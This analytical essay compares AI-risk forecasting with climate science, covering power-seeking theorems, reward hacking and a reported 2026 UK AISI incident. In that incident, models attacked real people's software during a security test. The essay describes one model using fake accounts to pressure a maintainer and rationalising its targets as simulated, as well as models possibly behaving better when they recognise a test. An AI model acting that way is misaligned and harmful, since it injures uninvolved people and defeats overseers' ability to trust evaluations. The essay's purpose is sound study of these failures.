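People care about temperature itself, but hardly anyone outside the field cares about a language model's average error on the next token. To get from a prediction of that error to a warning about AI, a forecaster also has to predict which abilities come with lower error, and then what people or AI systems will do with them.

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 shows how the first of these steps can fail. OpenAI successfully predicted how GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems. The report also covers hindsight neglect, which tests whether a model can recognize that a losing bet was wise or a winning bet was foolish. Earlier models had done worse on this test as they grew larger, but GPT-4 did very well. Extending the trend would have given the wrong answer for GPT-4, even though the predicted error was right.

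Predicting danger from ability is harder still. Forecasters in the 2025 survey estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risk from its models. The median forecasts were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for autonomy, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average squared error of these forecasts, the usual score for probabilities, was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 per cent every time. Three questions are a very small sample, and a fourth, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category. When forecasts rely on a company's own ratings, a change in the company's policy can make them impossible to check.

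The ratings also describe what an AI model could help somebody do, not the damage anyone has done with it. Abilities can grow faster than their effects. AI capabilities beat most forecasts between early 2025 and late 2026, but Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by then. No equation relates an AI model's abilities to their consequences the way N = F − λΔT relates forcing to warming.

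### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Scientists can test the physics in an old climate projection by adjusting it for actual emissions, because policy changes the forcing, F, but not the climate's response to it, λ.

AI safety researchers are trying to change the counterpart of λ. If they learn to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, a given level of capability will be less dangerous. Forecasts of how dangerous AI is affect how hard these researchers try and how much governments help them.

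Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of disaster is 30 per cent if nobody worries, and that it falls by half a percentage point for every point of risk that a trusted forecaster announces. If p is the announced risk, the actual risk is

r = 0.30 − 0.5p

Suppose a risk would be 30 per cent with no forecast, and each percentage point a forecaster announces lowers it by half a point. Announcing 30 per cent then lowers the risk to 15 per cent, which makes the forecast wrong. The only accurate announcement is 20 per cent, because 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20. To find it, the forecaster has to know how strongly people will react, and public concern was the question on which the 2025 survey did far worse than a forecast of "no change".

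Forecasters can avoid this circle by stating what they assume people will do. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues made their forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as technically feasible. Their November forecast for 2027 likewise assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and in the same post they urged companies to pause or slow down. They can honestly do both, just as a doctor can predict that a patient will die without treatment and then recommend the treatment.

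The forecast is hard to test because it assumes that companies don't slow down. If they do, and the predicted AI doesn't appear in 2027, Lifland and colleagues can reply that their condition was never met, while critics can claim that the AI was never coming. AI forecasters could try to settle the argument by rerunning their model with the computing power and staff that companies actually used. They would need companies to publish those figures, and a model good enough that a failure couldn't be blamed on almost any part of it.

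### A conditional claim that could fail

For claims about how AI systems behave, forecasters can write the safeguards into the condition, along with the training. Such a claim might read:

*If a developer takes a specified model and trains it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that it can pass by tampering with the tests, while a specified monitor penalises any tampering it detects, the trained model will tamper in at least 5 per cent of new tasks where the monitor is absent. The claim fails if the model tampers in 30 or fewer of 1,000 such tasks.*

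If the true rate were 5 per cent, we would expect about 50 cases, and the chance of 30 or fewer would be well under 1 per cent. Somebody who trusts the safeguard might predict a rate of 1 per cent, which would make more than 30 cases nearly impossible. The experiment could therefore count against either view. Public alarm cannot change the result, because the claim specifies what the developer does. But the developer has to publish the model, the monitor and the tasks beforehand, or a defender could decide afterwards that the monitor was the wrong kind.

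This claim is about cheating at programming, which is very different from escaping human control. Researchers could make the evidence more relevant to escape by testing increasingly capable models and using the weaker ones to predict how often the next will cheat, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's error. If the cheating rate kept falling as capability grew, people who expect it to rise would have to explain why.

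Yudkowsky and Soares's warning about superintelligence is also conditional. Climate scientists can use a model to study a disastrous emissions path without anyone producing the emissions, but nobody yet has a model of superintelligent AI that would allow a similar study.

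## Agreement, experiments and mechanisms in AI risk research

Climate scientists have always supplemented forecasts by tracing the physical steps from carbon dioxide to warming, checking those steps against observations, and asking what it means when different models agree. AI researchers cannot experiment on a superintelligence, but they have tried versions of all three methods with current AI systems.

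### How training can go wrong

Developers train many AI systems with rewards, but they can seldom specify exactly what they want, so they reward something easier to measure. In reward hacking, a system earns the reward without doing what its developers wanted. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of an agent that learned to put a bucket over its head because researchers had rewarded it for seeing fewer dry tomatoes.

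Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is correct. Researchers trained another agent to open chests with keys, and it also learned the goal of collecting keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. The two goals led to nearly the same behaviour during training, so the reward could not distinguish between them. Climate modellers have the same problem with offsetting errors.

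Researchers have repeatedly produced both faults in small systems, and few people dispute that they occur. Thorstad doubts that they will lead to catastrophe. He argues that as training covers more situations, a system has fewer chances to learn the wrong goal, and that language models understand human values too well to follow a badly worded instruction with monstrous results. When he told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer quickly and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

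### Why many goals make power useful

The argument that faults like these could lead to catastrophe is older than today's AI. Stephen Omohundro published a version in 2008, and in 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of the idea now called instrumental convergence. Some things, such as money, computing power and staying switched on, help with almost any goal. Bostrom inferred that intelligent systems with very different goals would probably pursue them.

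Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue so much of it that people will permanently lose control of their future if the agents succeed. Each claim is much stronger than the one before. Money, for example, would help Thorstad with most of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

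Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put part of the argument into mathematics. Their agent moves among a finite number of states of the world and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives each step's reward relative to the previous step's. The average covers all possible ways of assigning rewards to states. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which it can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two random draws averages more than a single draw.

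A small example shows how Turner and colleagues connect power to behaviour. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward can either be shut down or settle in one of three other states. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the largest reward in six of them, so avoiding shutdown is best in the other 18. If there were 99 other states instead of three, avoiding shutdown would be best in 99 per cent of the assignments. They proved results of this kind for a broad class of environments.

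Their proofs assume that the agent can see which state it is in and always finds the best course of action, and they count every order of rewards equally. Turner and colleagues point out that trained systems are rarely optimal, that agents can see only part of the situation in most real tasks, and that designers try to choose good rewards. They suspect, though, that rewards that avoid the problem are hard to find. In one case they construct, moving towards greater power is best for only a third of random rewards. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also notes that such theorems make substantial assumptions about the agent's situation. It defends a more general claim, that power is useful to many kinds of agent, but expressly does not argue that AI is therefore catastrophically dangerous.

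### What counting cannot show

Thorstad mainly objects that we learn little about a particular system's goals by counting the possible goals that would favour some action. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If the values he attaches to those two outcomes were swapped, he would be a robber, but it doesn't follow that he nearly became one, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. Training does not assign an AI's goals at random either.

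He also shows that the count depends on how the world is divided into states. If nine harmless states replace the single shutdown state in the example, and the agent can count sheep forever in each of them, then nine of the 12 states are harmless. By the same reasoning, three-quarters of the orders now send the agent to count sheep. Nobody would rely on this as a safety measure. But anyone who objects that a clever AI would treat the nine states as equivalent is admitting that the number of states was never good evidence about behaviour.

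I think this criticism is correct when the theorem is used as a forecast. The theorem is still useful as a baseline, because it shows that resistance to shutdown would be common if developers had no influence over goals. Experiments are needed to measure how far training moves a system away from that baseline.

### No energy balance, but many Earths

Every step in the calculation of climate sensitivity had a number and a margin of error. The best-known argument for AI catastrophe, in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version, has six steps: that powerful AI agents will become feasible by 2070, that people will have strong incentives to build them, that safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, that some unsafe ones will seek power over people, that this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all power, and that the loss would be a catastrophe. The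 middle steps have no evidence comparable to a laboratory measurement of carbon dioxide.

AI risk research also has no equivalent of the conservation of energy, which means that a planet gaining more energy than it loses has to warm until the two balance, however its clouds change. No known law connects a reward to the goal that a system learns from it, and the agent with the keys shows that the learned goal can differ from the one the reward was meant to teach. AI researchers can currently use the mechanisms to list things that can go wrong, but not to estimate how large the problems would be.

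Lucarini complained that climate science has one Earth and no laboratory, and climate scientists have to use a model to estimate what would have happened without greenhouse gases. AI researchers, by contrast, can take a system that misbehaved, restore it to its state just before it did so, change one fact and run it again 25 times.

### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, did this after one of its own tests went wrong. The test measured how well AI models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and some safety filters off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 of 122 runs in which agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine such runs, out of 43, to its model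 Claude Mythos 5.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. No harm resulted. In its reasoning, the model treated its targets as simulated characters in the exercise.

Mythos 5 may have sincerely believed that the maintainer was simulated, as people in security exercises often are. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. When a model works on a long task, software condenses its earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.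 They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the responses so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they stopped the model at the same point and asked whether an attack would harm a real person.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and harmful. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25. With so few runs, the true rate under that instruction could be from about 3 to 31 per cent, but the drop from 25 to three is much too large to be chance.

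A prohibition changed what Mythos 5 did, but facts about the victim did not. If the model had simply been mistaken, those facts should have stopped it, so the innocent explanation failed a severe test.

The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were also one-sided. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of bad argument in the answers they collected, and all of them supported the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. In 90 per cent of its answers on this question, Mythos 5 cited as evidence of simulation a file of a kind that real programmers also keep for their AI assistants. Now and then it even treated agreement between independent records as a sign of a good simulation, although disagreement would have been better evidence of one. Popper criticised this kind of reasoning, in which contrary evidence is counted as support.

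Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning that let the model finish its tasks, whether or not the reasoning was sound. They call their evidence indirect because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model. A developer could test the idea by training two copies of a model identically, except that one loses its reward whenever it finishes a task by forbidden means.

The result also weakens Thorstad's case for optimism, which relied on GPT-4o giving the right answer when he asked it about an atrocity. Mythos 5 also gave the right answers, but it continued the attack. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. This gap between answers and behaviour was clear in only three models when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, so its size depends partly on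 the question. Thorstad's larger point is unaffected, since attacking a stranger's software to win an exercise is very far from disempowering humanity.

### Newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise and, when it didn't, the main reason given in its reasoning.

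| Model | Developer | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
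| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less than it did. They also wrote much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 per cent of runs. The drop in attacks may reflect better behaviour or a better ability to recognise tests. OpenAI's models showed the opposite trend, and UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported that Astra attacked more than its two predecessors. But in 89 per cent of its runs, Astra correctly wrote that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

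Someone who trusts Astra can still say it attacked because it knew nobody was there, and someone who distrusts Opus 5.5 can say it held back because it knew somebody was watching. These are auxiliary assumptions of the kind Duhem described, and both can be tested. If the first is right, Astra's rate should fall when researchers make the simulation more convincing, and if the second is right, Opus 5.5's should rise when they disguise the purpose of the test. Until someone has tried this, neither the 32 per cent nor the zero is a reliable guide to what the models would do in real use.

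The two zeros in the table also have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly declined because an attack was out of bounds, while GPT-5.5 mostly couldn't find a way to carry one out.

### Whether anyone predicted it

Omohundro and Bostrom wrote long before any AI could have done what Mythos 5 did, and its behaviour resembles what they described. It had a goal and sought access to other people's systems as a means to achieve it. This is some evidence for their claims, but it would be stronger if they had said which systems would do this, in what circumstances and how often. They did not, and if all eight models had behaved perfectly, a defender could have replied that the models were still too weak or had recognised that they were being tested.

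The resemblance is also looser than it first appears. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was trying to finish its assigned task. A system that will do harm to complete a task is dangerous, but it need not want power for later tasks. Instrumental convergence, however, was supposed to explain why AI would resist control in general.

Cyber Daily quotes AISI's statement that the agents' activity was "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". AISI's staff had misconfigured the task, leaving no apparent solution, and had not thought it necessary to tell models with alignment training to leave real people alone. A severe test needs an observation that surprises well-informed people, but someone also has to derive it from the theory beforehand, and I know of no one who derived this one.

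Other tests have given the warnings less support. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. UK AISI later tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way. Mythos Preview did so 7 per cent of the time, two other models did so 3 and 4 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did.

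After its models had broken into real systems during other security tests, Anthropic ran a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly by looking first for signs of internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious. In those four, according to Anthropic, the models never tried to hide what they had done or to coordinate with other agents. This counts against the prediction that current models routinely scheme in secret, but not against the more limited prediction that models take harmful shortcuts when the legitimate route through a hard task is blocked.

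The table suggests a prediction that could fail. If mainly obstacles kept GPT-5.5 from attacking, removing them from the simulation should produce attacks. A proponent could predict attacks in at least 5 per cent of runs. If another 500 runs produced none, the proponent would have been wrong about that model, and could not blame the result on the model being too weak, since the researchers would have removed the obstacles.

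### Agreement among people

In 2023 AI experts and public figures signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament that September, as Bareis and colleagues recount. Repeating it made the warning more influential but added no evidence for it.

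Experts also depend on one another, though less visibly. Thorstad quotes several recent definitions of instrumental convergence that closely follow Bostrom's 2012 definition, and he notes that most of the later theorems about power-seeking build on the model by Turner and colleagues. If counting goals is a mistake, most of these theorems share it, just as climate models that share code can share its errors. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that jurors judge independently, so it gives little support for relying on agreement among experts who draw on the same sources.

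AI researchers who answer surveys are not independent of one another either, and they are self-selected, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out. The sceptics have the same lack of independence. Superforecasters tend to start from how often similar things have happened before, and if that habit fails for unprecedented technology, it will fail for most of them at once. Agreement within either camp is therefore weak evidence that the camp is right. There is also no general agreement to explain, because AI experts and superforecasters remained far apart in the 2022 tournament.

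A conclusion reached from different premises may be robust, but only if each set of premises is plausible by itself. Bareis and colleagues found that some papers measured AI by its performance against people, as in the Turing test or in games, while others defined dangerous AI as sentient or self-aware. The hypothesis that a machine will fear its own death is separate from the hypothesis that it will merely want more computers. If a reader believes neither, the fact that both lead to the same conclusion gives that conclusion no extra support.

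### The same result in different models

Six of eight models trying the same kind of attack is a better kind of agreement than survey respondents sharing an opinion. A respondent can adopt a colleague's opinion, but telling GPT-6 Astra that Mythos 5 attacked cannot make it attack. The test could also have come out negative, as it did for two models.

The six results still aren't independent. Developers train their models on much of the same text from the internet, with similar methods, so one feature of those methods could explain the behaviour in all of them. The study also used one Anthropic model, Opus 5, both to simulate the outside world and to classify what every model did, itself included. If Opus 5 was too quick to label something an attack, the rates above zero may all be too high. Repeating the study with another company's model in its place would show whether this matters.

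Winsberg's rule for climate models, that a new result helps when it rules out a rival explanation, also applies to AI risk research. Finding the behaviour in OpenAI's models ruled out a quirk of Anthropic's training as the explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite incidents involving models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, which make it hard to attribute the behaviour to AISI's broken task. The behaviour may still be limited to security exercises, in which somebody has told the model to break into something. Anthropic considers it unlikely in ordinary use. Even a few bookkeeping tasks in which the legitimate route is blocked might help to settle whether it occurs there, but more security challenges would not.

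The investigators were only partly independent. AISI and Anthropic exchanged findings while they worked and published their analyses on the same day. Their similar conclusions are therefore weaker evidence than if they had worked apart. AISI has since begun sharing the transcripts with METR for a separate review.

Some claims need more replication than others. One well-documented case is enough to show that some current models will attack a stranger to finish a task. A claim about future models in general needs results from systems that differ in size, training and purpose.

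### How two international reports express doubt

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote its second edition, which came out in February 2026 with the backing of some 30 governments. Like an IPCC assessment, it reviews existing research and leaves policy choices to others.

The IPCC condenses disagreement into a level of confidence and, where it can, a probability. The AI report has no fixed scale of probabilities and mostly describes disagreement in words. For example, it reports that some experts find it implausible that people could lose control of AI, while others think it likely.

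The statement that experts disagree describes the field fairly, and a made-up probability would be worse. But nobody can score the statement as they could a batch of the IPCC's "likely" ranges, because it will be true whatever AI does.

The AI report's writers could borrow a different part of the IPCC's system, its grades for the evidence and agreement behind claims that have no probability attached. The claim that some current models take harmful, unauthorised action in security tests would get a high grade. The claim that most advanced AI will seek power over people would get a low one, because it rests largely on a few related arguments and experts are split. Grading each claim separately would also let readers see whether its grade rose or fell between editions. For example, the IPCC raised its confidence that climate models exaggerate warming high in the tropical atmosphere, even though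 this finding counts against models it relies on.
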